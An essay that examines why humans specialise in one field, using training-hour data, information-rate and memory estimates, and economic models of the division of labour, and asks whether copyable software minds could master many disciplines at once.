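# Could a software mind master many disciplines at once? Human specialisation, its causes, and the breadth of machine systems

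## What does the argument claim?

Specialisation means concentrating one's learning and work on one field or a few. A field, or discipline, is a body of knowledge and skill that people normally train for years to practise, such as organic chemistry or contract law. Most people who excel in any field excel in only one. A familiar explanation is that a person has one brain, one lifetime and no way to copy what somebody else knows. If that explanation is complete, a mind without those limits has no reason to be narrow. The obvious candidate is a software mind, meaning any system that does cognitive work as a program on a computer. Software minds include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They would also include a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular human brain in enough detail to behave as that person would.

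Public debate tends to include only parts of the argument. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told an interviewer that almost anyone can enjoy the services of "a great polymath", according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He stated the conclusion without its premises. The Kirkus review of *Genesis*, the book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, gives only a premise, that the skull limits the human brain while AI can grow without limit. The two remarks together are still not a full argument, because skull size is only one restriction on what a person can learn, and computers also have limits, including chips, electricity and money.

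### The premises

A fuller version runs as follows.

1. People are narrow because they have limited time, limited computation and limited communication.
2. Software does not share these limits.
3. Nothing else forces a mind to be narrow.
4. Therefore a software mind could master many fields.

Mastery here means performing at the level of an established professional in the field, not only recalling its facts. The conclusion is fairly modest because it claims only that a software mind could master many disciplines at once. It would remain true even if nobody ever built such a system or if a collection of narrow programs turned out cheaper. The argument assumes that software can master at least one field.

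Premise 1 is a causal claim about people, and it may be only partly true. Evidence comes from studies of how long experts train and how much of a growing literature one person can absorb. The premise also depends on what people would do with extra time. If a chemist with two hundred healthy years would spend them all on chemistry, then a short life is not the reason she doesn't learn law.

Premise 2 is false if read literally, since every computer has finite memory and every training run takes time. The defensible version is that these limits constrain software far less than they constrain people. The relevant evidence is what programs can do that brains cannot, such as copying themselves exactly. Nick Bostrom and Kaj Sotala, who both write on the future of AI, have listed such advantages.

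Premise 3 is the hardest to defend because it denies that any further cause exists, so a single good counterexample would refute it. One possible cause is limited capacity: a network of fixed size might have to give up depth in one field to gain breadth across several. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have publicly disputed a closely related point. Another possible cause is negative transfer, where training on one task worsens performance on another. Experiments on whether skill carries over between fields, in people and in language models, are directly relevant to this premise, and so is the mathematics of what finite networks can represent.

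The conclusion can be checked without relying on the premises. A single existing system that performed at a professional level in law, medicine and engineering would establish it, regardless of why humans specialise. If today's systems fall short, later ones might still succeed.

### Three human limits

The list of limits in premise 1 comes from the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He aimed to explain people rather than forecast machines. He uses these limits to explain rapid learning, the ability to break problems into parts, and culture that accumulates over generations. He explicitly connects division of labour only with limited communication. The links from limited time and limited computation to division of labour are inferences from his account, though short ones.

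Limited time means that a person has one lifetime in which to gather experience. Suppose that mastering field *i* takes *tᵢ* hours of training and that a life offers *H* hours for training. A person can then master a set of fields only if

Σ *tᵢ* ≤ *H*.

If a town needs twelve fields, each takes equally long to learn, and a person can learn only three in a lifetime, then the town must divide the labour among at least four people. This model treats each field as if it were learned from nothing. In practice, knowing some physics presumably makes structural engineering quicker to learn, which would reduce the total learning time, while interference between fields would increase it. The model explains why nobody covers all twelve fields, but not why most people stop at one. That requires another factor, such as a reward for going deeper in a field one already knows.

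Each person's computation is limited to what one brain can do. A problem too large for that brain has to be split into pieces, which one person could work on in sequence but a group can work on in parallel. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) argues that this helps only if the task splits into subtasks whose results people can usefully recombine. It also notes that individuals get better at their part by specialising in it, so dividing work for convenience can lead to differences in skill.

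Limited communication means that people cannot transfer the contents of one brain to another and must rely on speech, writing and gesture, which are all slow. A surgeon cannot pass on her training in an afternoon, so nearly everyone else finds it easier to consult her than to learn surgery. Griffiths points out that this limit also makes the other two limits worse. If people could copy experience, a short life would matter much less, because each generation would start where the previous one stopped. If they could link brains, the size of a single brain would matter less too.

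An earlier paper, *Living Together* (2017), compared human and machine intelligence by how much each can compute and communicate. Griffiths added time as a third factor, which matters most to the argument about mastery because mastery takes years.

Slow communication also makes it harder to divide labour. Vélez, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*, compare human groups to networks of computers that work by passing messages. They use their own collaboration as an example. Five people writing a paper together can go beyond what any one of them knows, but they must agree on the main points, avoid editing the same passage simultaneously, and cope when a colleague stops answering. Working together makes sense when the gain in computing power outweighs these difficulties. A single mind with all five kinds of expertise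 would avoid many of them, which is a practical reason to care whether such a mind is possible. Vélez and colleagues, who include Griffiths, also acknowledge that cognitive science has no formal account of how people divide cognitive labour. Premise 1 therefore rests on a plausible derivation that nobody has yet turned into a tested theory.

Experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt that the three limits are the only cause. In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021) had pairs of people play a repeated game that allowed several ways of splitting the work but no explicit negotiation. Most pairs finished with an efficient split. The players had no years of training at stake, so the shortness of life cannot explain why they divided the work. The structure of the task rewarded separate roles. Although a role in a laboratory game is very different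 from a profession, the result suggests that dividing work can be useful for reasons that would also apply to software.

### How a language model learns

Most of the evidence about software minds concerns language models, and it depends on a handful of technical terms.

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, a number that engineers call a weight or parameter. Everything the network has learned is in these numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts them so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

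A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026), a mathematical paper with a convenient set of definitions, describes the usual training objective as a penalty on the probability that the model gave to the true next token. For a text of *n* tokens the penalty is

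*L*(θ) = − Σ log *p*θ(*tⱼ* | *t₁*, …, *tⱼ₋₁*),

where θ stands for all the weights and the sum runs over the *n* tokens. A model that gave the true token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.7 for it. At a probability of one in a hundred the penalty is about 4.6. Training pushes the total down.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it involves billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The corpus may include both a chemistry textbook and a volume of contract law, and in the simplest design every page of either one adjusts the same set of weights. What the model learns in one field can therefore directly help or damage what it learns in another, whereas a person who has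 read only law has no knowledge of chemistry to damage. This interaction makes premise 3 partly an engineering question.

Two kinds of further training usually follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. A developer who wants a model to read scans can continue its training on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from human judges or, for work such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check where one exists. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but years may pass before anyone knows whether a treatment plan or a foundation design was sound. A model that has read widely in pretraining therefore may not get equally broad practice later. *Geometric Realizations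 of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* notes that further training can also do harm, and a gain in one skill may come with a loss in another.

A trained model's weights are numbers, so a developer can save them as a file and run the same model on many machines, which nobody can do with a human expert.

### What "at once" can mean

Mastering many disciplines at once could mean three things, and which one is meant affects what evidence is relevant. One mind could hold many skills, regardless of which it is using. It could learn them during the same period. Or it could use them at the same moment.

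A physician might also be a structural engineer, having qualified as an engineer at twenty-five and then gone to medical school. She learned the two skills one after the other, and on an ordinary morning on her hospital ward she uses only one. But when the hospital asks her whether an upper floor can carry a heavy scanner and still leave a clear route for emergency patients, she spends an hour using both on the same problem.

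A software project can also learn several fields at once without any single program mastering them all. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a program and trains one on medicine and the other on engineering during the same month. Neither copy knows both fields until something combines what they learned. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, imagined a human equivalent of this combining, where everyone in the room takes a different course and afterwards everyone knows all of them. Copying a whole-brain emulation of a physician without further training, however, would produce more physicians but no engineer.

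Suppose a single model holds both fields in its weights, and a company runs a thousand copies of it. Half answer medical questions while the other half check beams. Both skills are in use at once, but no copy combines them. Griffiths observes that one machine intelligence could control several bodies, which is close to this case. Using both skills together on one problem, as with the scanner, is a further achievement. A human physician and a human engineer can also do this together in a meeting, although neither has the other's skill.

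The argument's conclusion requires only that one mind hold many skills. Learning them in parallel is a way to get there quickly. Much of the benefit over a team would probably come from using the skills together, but a system could master twenty fields and still be poor at noticing when a question in one depends on another. Testing a model on separate questions in twenty subjects does not measure that ability.

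### Knowing a field and practising it

A second weakness of such tests is that they mostly measure knowledge. A structural engineer knows how to calculate the load on a beam, but she also interprets incomplete soil surveys, decides which of the architect's requests to refuse, and signs the drawings. Mastery, in the sense the argument requires, means being able to do all of this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on tests and how they perform in practice. Leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. In some simulated settings, models diagnosed patients more accurately than human physicians did, but they lacked the reliability and consistency that a real clinic requires. One study cited in the report found that an AI agent,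 a model equipped to carry out tasks with software tools, could write working code, but people had to put considerable effort into it before a real project could use it. The faults were in documentation, formatting and general quality, which a programming exam would barely test.

High scores can even overstate knowledge, because a model may have memorised the answers if the exam questions were in its training text. Most developers do not disclose whether they were. The scores date from 2025 and systems have improved since, but later, higher scores would be open to the same objection.

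Many fields also involve physical work. A program without a capable robot cannot set a broken arm, however much orthopaedics its weights contain. For medicine, the argument is best read as covering diagnosis, choice of treatment and a physician's other cognitive work. A claim that software has mastered surgery would need a different kind of evidence.

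## How much can one person learn in a lifetime?

The number of fields a person can learn in a lifetime depends on how long each one takes and how many hours the person has for learning. Researchers have measured training time most carefully in chess, where every serious tournament player has a numerical skill rating.

### How long mastery takes

The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a chess master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours on the game. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, checked this with a questionnaire given to 104 players in Argentina. Players reported how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, alone and with others, including tournament games. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied the weekly figures by 52 and totalled the hours each player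 had spent before reaching a rating of 2200, the usual threshold for a master. The average was 11,053 hours among the 34 players for whom they could calculate it.

Players varied widely around the average. The fastest became a master after 3,016 hours and the slowest after 23,608, and some had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Hours of study alone varied even more, from 728 to 16,120. Players recalled all these figures from memory, and someone looking back over twenty years may be far off, but only very poor memory could create an eightfold difference by itself.

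A chess master is much stronger than most club players but well below a grandmaster, whose rating usually exceeds 2500. A master is therefore fairly comparable to an established professional, although an engineer at a similar level may have needed more or fewer hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours is five years of full-time work, which is roughly right for a profession.

The figure of 10,000 hours became famous through the psychologist Anders Ericsson's work on violinists. According to Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), the best violinists in his 1993 study had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Ericsson and his colleagues called this deliberate practice, meaning structured activity intended to improve performance. They argued that differences in the amount of deliberate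 practice largely account for differences in performance, and that exceptional performance can be rare without innate talent being rare. If that were right, everyone could learn about the same amount in a lifetime.

Macnamara and colleagues tested the claim by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They measured how much of the variance in performance, roughly the spread between better and worse performers, goes along with differences in accumulated practice. (A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance.) *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives their corrected figures. Practice explains 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music and a fifth in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in the professions. Across all the studies, it explains 14%.

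The figure for professions rests on seven results from 321 people, so it is weaker evidence against Ericsson than it looks. Even a large sample could give a low figure in a field where practice is essential. If every surgeon in a sample had 15,000 hours of training, hours would explain none of the differences between them, though none could have operated without that training. Hambrick and colleagues accept that nobody becomes an expert without training, and dispute only how far it explains why one person outperforms another.

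Ericsson did not accept the results. Hambrick and colleagues report that he rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they violated his criteria for deliberate practice, although he had earlier cited several of them to support his own view. After the same group published a second meta-analysis, on sport, Ericsson (2016) objected that it left out two estimates for coach-led individual training, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. At face value, these would mean that practice explains at least three-quarters of the variance. However, both come from comparisons between groups of athletes, which tend to give large figures. In the 2014 analysis by Macnamara and colleagues, as first published, practice explained 26% of the variance in studies that compared groups such as amateurs and professionals, but 8% in studies that used standard objective scores.

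Both sides of this dispute agree that expertise takes long training, which limits how many fields anyone can master in a lifetime. They disagree about whether the same amount of training would be enough for everyone, and the evidence from chess players suggests that it would not. Quick learners can master more fields than slow ones, and some people may never master some fields however long they practise.

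### The lifetime sum

Sixteen waking hours a day for sixty years come to about 350,000 hours. If each field takes 10,000 hours of training, a person could learn at most 35 fields. Nobody comes near that number, because people can't spend every waking hour on training. The hours deducted below for other activities are rough assumptions.

Between the ages of 10 and 70, paid work at 2,000 hours a year takes about five and a half hours out of the average day, weekends included, and school takes somewhat less in the early years. Meals, housework, travel and family might take another six, which leaves between four and five hours for learning. Giving up the job would add less learning time than it frees, because on Ericsson's theory, as Gobet and Campitelli describe it, people can keep up deliberate practice for only a few hours a day. Four hours a day for sixty years is about 88,000 hours, enough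 for just under nine fields. The job may add one more, since a lawyer, for example, also learns law at work.

People also forget, so a field that somebody has mastered continues to cost time. Suppose a person has *A* hours a year for practice, needs *T* hours to master a field, and must then spend *u* hours a year to keep it up. Whatever upkeep doesn't consume goes into the next field. After *y* years the number of fields is roughly

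*N* = (*A*/*u*) × (1 − exp(−*uy*/*T*)).

Someone who practises four hours a day has about 1,460 hours a year (*A*). If a field takes 10,000 hours to master and 100 hours a year (*u*) to keep up, or about two hours a week, the formula gives 6.6 fields in sixty years. A longer life would raise that number, but not above *A*/*u*, here about 15 fields, because upkeep would then take up all the practice time. Forgetting would therefore stop a person from mastering everything even in an endless life, unless keeping up one field also helped to keep up another.

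The allowance of two hours a week for upkeep is a guess, and research on forgetting does little to improve it. Thalheimer (2010), in *How Much Do People Forget?*, reviewed memory experiments for a consultancy and found that people forgot between 0% and 94% of what they had learned. Even when the tests came three days to a week after learning, losses ranged from 2% to 89%. Because losses vary so much, no single allowance can be right for every field.

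Older people generally learn new skills more slowly, and leaving out the last ten years reduces the result to 5.7 fields. Starting a field late may also limit how far a person gets in it. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, about one in four of the players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, against one in 55 of those who began later. The gap was much smaller for the lower, national standard, which 76% of the early starters and 55% of the later ones reached. At four hours a day each field takes nearly seven years, so a person who started at 10 and learned fields one after another would begin the second at about 17. If other fields resemble chess, starting at that age makes it moderately harder to reach a good professional level and much harder to reach the very top. Starting age correlated with rating even after Gobet and Campitelli allowed for total practice,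 but it may not be the cause, because children who start early may also be more gifted or have more ambitious parents.

Differences in learning speed change the result about as much as all these deductions together. The last column below assumes four hours of practice a day for fifty years and 100 hours a year of upkeep for each field.

| Hours to master one field | Fields, using every waking hour for 60 years | Fields, after the deductions |
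|---|---|---|
| 3,016 (quickest chess master) | 116 | 12 |
| 10,000 (round figure) | 35 | 6 |
| 23,608 (slowest chess master) | 15 | 3 |

Four hours a day is also a lot. A parent with a full-time job might manage one, which would lower the middle row to about one and a half fields, plus whatever the job teaches. So lack of time may explain much of why ordinary working people learn so few fields. It explains much less about a professional violinist or scientist who has four hours a day and spends them all on the same field.

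### How fast information gets in

Mastery takes thousands of hours, and one possible reason is that people absorb information slowly. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A book of 100,000 words therefore takes seven hours. At four hours a day for sixty years, a person could read about 12,500 such books.

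Reading speed is a small part of the problem. Suppose a field has a reading list of fifty long textbooks. Reading them once at the normal speed for non-fiction takes 350 hours. Textbooks are harder, but even at a quarter of that speed the list takes 1,400 hours. Most of the 10,000 hours must therefore go into something else, such as solving problems, making mistakes and working out what went wrong.

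In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behaviour more generally, covering action and perception as well as reading. Their figure is about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. They estimate how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task.

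An advanced typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits a second. How hard the fingers strike the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

The mind may work much faster than the fingers can move, so Zheng and Meister also consider tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a solver has to take in about 65 bits. One record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Another studied binary digits for five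 minutes and later recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of about 5 bits a second.

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough centre, and some tasks exceed it. Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and object recognition at 30 to 50. These differences are small beside the gap that interests them, between 10 bits a second and the about one billion that the senses gather. But a factor of three or four matters when estimating how much a person can learn in a lifetime.

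Critics have mostly questioned what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. A senior chemist can tell a colleague in four words how to rescue a failing reaction, but a beginner would get almost nothing from them. The number of bits a trained person receives is therefore a poor guide to how much they can do with them.

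Another objection is that people may learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply by citing an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens had seen lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact completely requires only log₂(180/40) bits, or about two. The example shows that a visible change in the brain can involve very little information, but it is weak evidence about skilled perception in general. A radiologist who has learned to spot faint fractures has presumably learned much finer distinctions, many of which she could not put into words.

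### How much stays in

People don't necessarily retain what they take in. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory contains around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer reached this figure. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes to days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would improve the score. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, and the difference between the two groups' scores showed how much the first group had remembered. Dividing that amount by the time spent studying gave about two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits.

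Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also notes that Landauer did not measure how much a person learns when learning to ride a bicycle, and many professions involve skills of that kind. A more basic limitation for the question of breadth is that Landauer estimated how much people have learned, not how much they could hold. He speculated that the brain's capacity is much larger than its contents, and that the surplus makes human recall so flexible.

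Estimates of capacity usually start from synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, because most neuroscientists believe that memories are stored in the strengths of these connections. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each and get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which they round to 50 terabytes, half a million times Landauer's figure. They call this a vast overestimate, since it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would produce a working brain. They also estimate that a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The human genome would add another 0.8 gigabytes, on the generous assumption that all of it describes the brain.

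Synapses may not be the right thing to count. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) collects evidence against the standard view that synapses store memories. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small outgrowths that mark synaptic connections are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still remember it after metamorphosis, although the relevant synapses break down in between. Cook speculates that cells instead store memories through the way they read their DNA. If something like this is true, we can't estimate how much a person can remember by counting synapses.

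### One task at a time

A person who has mastered six fields can use only a small part of that knowledge at any moment. Working memory, which holds information while a person thinks about it, has room for about four items, according to a widely used estimate. Training partly makes up for this limit because an expert can treat a familiar pattern as a single item, as chess players do with positions on the board. A physician who is also a structural engineer might hold "the load on this floor" as one item where a beginner would need several.

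Attention is a harder limit to overcome. When two tasks compete for a response, people must finish dealing with the first before they respond to the second, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister give other examples of this restriction. A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not five, and chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage under time pressure. One explanation they consider is that nervous systems originally evolved to steer an animal, which is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, but they add that this doesn't explain how the brain's circuits impose the restriction.

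A person can concentrate on only one demanding task at a time, but this does not reduce the number of fields she can hold in memory. A physician deciding where to put a heavy scanner can think about the floor for ten minutes and about her patients for the next ten. The restriction matters far more during training. Nobody can work on a contract and practise a violin sonata at the same time and make normal progress in both, so the hours that different fields require add up. A mind that could attend to ten lessons at once could learn ten fields in the time a person needs for one.

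### Energy, distance and size

People also cannot enlarge their brains when they want to learn more. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, and brains with more neurons need more energy. But Cook points out that working on a difficult problem raises the brain's energy demand only marginally. A student exhausted after four hours of practice has therefore probably not run out of fuel, and more fuel might not let her work longer.

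Signals travel more slowly in the brain than in electronics. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 100 metres a second and the thinnest at about one metre a second or less. Crossing 15 centimetres takes 1.5 milliseconds at the higher speed and 150 at the lower. Jiang reports that evolution seems to have largely prevented larger brains from being slower, despite their longer connections. Mammalian brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, possibly because larger brains have a few thick, fast fibres for long distances. Thick fibres take up space, and the skull has to fit through the birth canal, so brain size cannot increase indefinitely.

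These physical limits presumably restrict how fast a person can think, and therefore how many hours it takes to learn a field. There is no sign that they directly limit how many fields a person can learn. Nobody has found that a person's brain needs noticeably more power or space after they qualify in a second profession.

### Which limit binds first

Practice time is the most likely of these limits to stop a person first. Ten thousand hours at 10 bits a second come to 3.6 × 10⁸ bits, or 45 megabytes, and if Zheng and Meister are roughly right, a person cannot take in much more than that while mastering a field. The synapse-based capacity would hold more than a million such fields. If only one ten-thousandth of it were usable, it would still hold about 140, but a person has time to master only about six.

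The comparison holds even if the estimates are far off. Someone who took in 10 bits every waking second for sixty years, and forgot none of it, would accumulate about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Storage would run out first only if the usable capacity were less than one part in 40,000 of the synapse-based figure. That is possible if Cook's doubts about synapses are justified, but none of his evidence points to a capacity that small.

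Time is harder to separate from the speed of intake, because slow intake is one reason training takes so long, though the reading-list calculation suggests it is not the main one. Someone who read ten times faster would save a few hundred hours out of 10,000, or perhaps a little over a thousand if the textbooks were very hard. Jiang argues that bodily skills are especially hard to acquire through shortcuts of this kind. A pianist has to strike a wrong note, hear it and adjust, many thousands of times, and a pattern of brain activity copied from another pianist would not fit her own hands. It is an open question how far this applies to purely intellectual skills.

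Forgetting is the one fact that is hard to reconcile with the brain having abundant storage. It is not obvious why anyone with room to spare should need two hours a week to keep up a field. New learning may interfere with old, or the information may still be there but the person can no longer find it. Either would mean that memory limits people in a way that estimates of storage capacity miss. However, people make up for forgetting with hours of upkeep, and those hours still count against the same limited time.

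## Would people specialise even with more time?

A violinist with four hours a day for practice could spend one of them on contract law, but few do. Economists have an explanation that would apply even if people had more time. Learning a skill takes the same effort whether a person later uses it every day or once a year, so people gain most by learning a few skills and using them constantly.

The idea goes back to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), which opens with the division of labour. Smith thought workers who divide a job produce more for three reasons: repetition makes them more dexterous, they lose no time moving between tasks, and someone who does a single task all day is more likely to invent a machine for it. Even workers of equal talent would gain in these ways. He believed the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation, since a specialist in a small village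 soon runs out of customers.

### Learning as a fixed cost

The economist Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, emphasised that learning is a fixed cost, meaning it does not vary with later use. A surgeon trains for years whether she then operates twice a day or twice a month. If she operates twice a day, the cost is spread over many more operations.

A simple model shows how strong this motive is. Suppose a career offers *T* hours for training and work together, and each field takes *F* hours to learn. Someone who learns *k* fields has

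*T* − *kF*

hours left in which to use them. Let *T* be 80,000 hours, or forty years at 2,000 hours a year, and let *F* be 10,000, which is close to the average for chess masters. One field leaves 70,000 hours for work and four fields leave 40,000. The person with four fields can still do only one job at a time. If an hour of work is worth the same in every field, she has given up 30,000 hours of income and gained nothing. To come out even she would have to earn 75% more per hour than a specialist.

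The same calculation for longer careers suggests what more time would change.

| Hours in a career | Left for work after one field | Left for work after four fields | Extra hourly pay needed to justify four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 | 75% |
| 160,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 | 25% |
| 800,000 | 790,000 | 760,000 | 4% |

A longer career weakens the motive to specialise but does not reverse it. The three additional fields take 30,000 hours in every row, and they add no income unless somebody pays extra for the combination. An engineer with a medical degree might earn that extra by designing implants, but probably not by alternating between bridges and a clinic. In a career of 800,000 hours, though, 30,000 hours is such a small share that curiosity alone might justify it.

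### When further study keeps paying

The fixed-cost model assumes there is nothing more to learn after *F* hours. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) assumes instead that further study of a task always makes a worker more productive at it. The workers in its model start out identical, so any differences in skill come from specialising.

In their model a product requires many tasks, all of them essential, and the task with the lowest output limits the total. Each worker divides the hours available for a task between studying it and doing it. If *n* people share the tasks equally, each has *n* times as long for every task she keeps. Output per person is then

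*y* = *A* × *H*ᵞ × *n*ᶿ,

where *H* is general knowledge, γ measures how much that knowledge helps, θ measures how strongly study of a task raises productivity, and *A* is a constant. If θ is 0.5, people in a team of four each produce twice as much as someone who does every task alone.

Becker and Murphy give each worker one unit of time. Giving each worker *L* units instead, to represent a longer life, multiplies output per person by *L*¹⁺ᶿ, whether people work in teams or alone. The advantage of a team of four is therefore still 4ᶿ, so a chemist with two hundred healthy years would have as strong a reason to stay in chemistry as one with forty.

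Becker and Murphy argue that coordination costs are usually what stops teams from growing until everyone has a minute speciality. In a larger team, members have more reason to shirk, more opportunity to demand concessions by threatening to withhold their work, and more chances to misinform one another. The best team size is the point at which the gain from one more specialist equals the added cost. Suppose output per person is √*n* and coordination costs each member 0.1*n*. The best team has 25 people, each of whom nets 2.5 units, compared with 0.9 for someone working alone. If coordination costs halve, the best size rises to 100. If everybody's working time doubles, and the cost of coordination doubles with it, the best size rises to 50, so in this example longer lives make people more specialised.

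Which model fits better depends on whether extra skill is still useful after mastery. In tournament chess it is, because a master will usually lose to a grandmaster. A lawyer who drafts routine wills may reach a point where further study makes no difference to her clients, so the fixed-cost model is more realistic for work like hers. People in such fields could learn a much wider range of subjects if they lived longer.

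Becker and Murphy support their emphasis on coordination mostly with examples. Few paediatricians specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to take her to several doctors. Specialists are more common for liver disease and cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat. More people take joint degrees in law and economics than in medicine and economics, and Becker and Murphy point out that a medical degree requires a much larger investment than a law degree. The fixed-cost model would predict this difference, since a second field is worth learning only if it costs less than dealing with somebody else who knows it.

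Becker and Murphy also use examples against Smith. A large city has many psychiatrists with practically the same skills, so a lack of patients cannot be what stops them from specialising further. Smith's own pin makers could have merged their factories and divided the work more finely. Becker and Murphy concede that there are other possible explanations, such as differences in quality between the psychiatrists or separate local markets for the pin factories. Their examples make it plausible that coordination costs limit specialisation, but do not show by how much.

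### Copying the learner

The economic reasons for specialising change if a mind can be copied. Suppose that one mind spends 40,000 hours learning four fields and its owner then makes 1,000 copies. That is 40 hours of learning per copy, compared with 10 if the mind had learned only one field. Specialising therefore saves each copy 30 hours in a career of 80,000, and a copy that knew all four fields would make up the difference if it earned less than 0.04% more per hour.

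The owner could also train four minds, each in a different field, and make 250 copies of each. That produces 1,000 workers for the same 40,000 hours of learning, so total learning time is no longer a reason to prefer either arrangement. The broad mind needs less coordination, because a paediatrician who is also a liver specialist doesn't need to refer the child to anyone. The four narrow minds can be ready sooner because they can train simultaneously, unless the broad one can also learn several fields in parallel.

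Becker and Murphy's model gives a similar result. Their specialists do better because they spend more hours studying for each task. If one mind did all that studying and every member of the team were a copy of it, each task would get the same hours of study without anyone specialising. Identical copies that share their learning therefore lack the reason that identical human workers have to become different from one another.

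The figure of 40 hours leaves out the time needed to keep up as fields change, which copying doesn't reduce if each copy has to keep up separately. It also leaves out running the mind, which matters more. A mind that holds four fields may need more computation for every hour of work, and every copy would need that extra computation. If breadth added just 5% to each hour's computation, the extra over 80,000 hours would equal 4,000 hours of work per copy, a hundred times the figure for learning. The figure also omits the value of combining fields, which could make breadth worthwhile despite the extra computation.

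### The growing burden of knowledge

Becker and Murphy argue that specialisation should increase as knowledge grows, because general knowledge makes studying each task more productive. They estimate that no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians by about 1990.

The economist Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives a different reason to expect the same trend. Nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and every advance makes it further away for the next generation. In his model, an inventor chooses an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, and a breadth *b* of expertise within it. The area has a depth *D*, the amount of knowledge underlying it, which grows as technology advances. Education costs

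(*bD*)ᵋ,

where ε is a positive constant. Broader inventors have more ideas but pay more for their education. If depth doubles and an inventor spends no more on education, breadth has to fall by half.

Jones tested the idea on American patents. His data cover 2.9 million patents granted between 1963 and 1999, although most of the analysis uses the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onwards, which name their inventors. He obtained ages for about 55,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to a public website of birthdays. He found three trends:

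- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. It rose in every one of 36 technological categories.
- The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade, among people whose first patent in the data came between the ages of 25 and 35.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next. The probability fell by about 6% a decade between 1975 and 1993.

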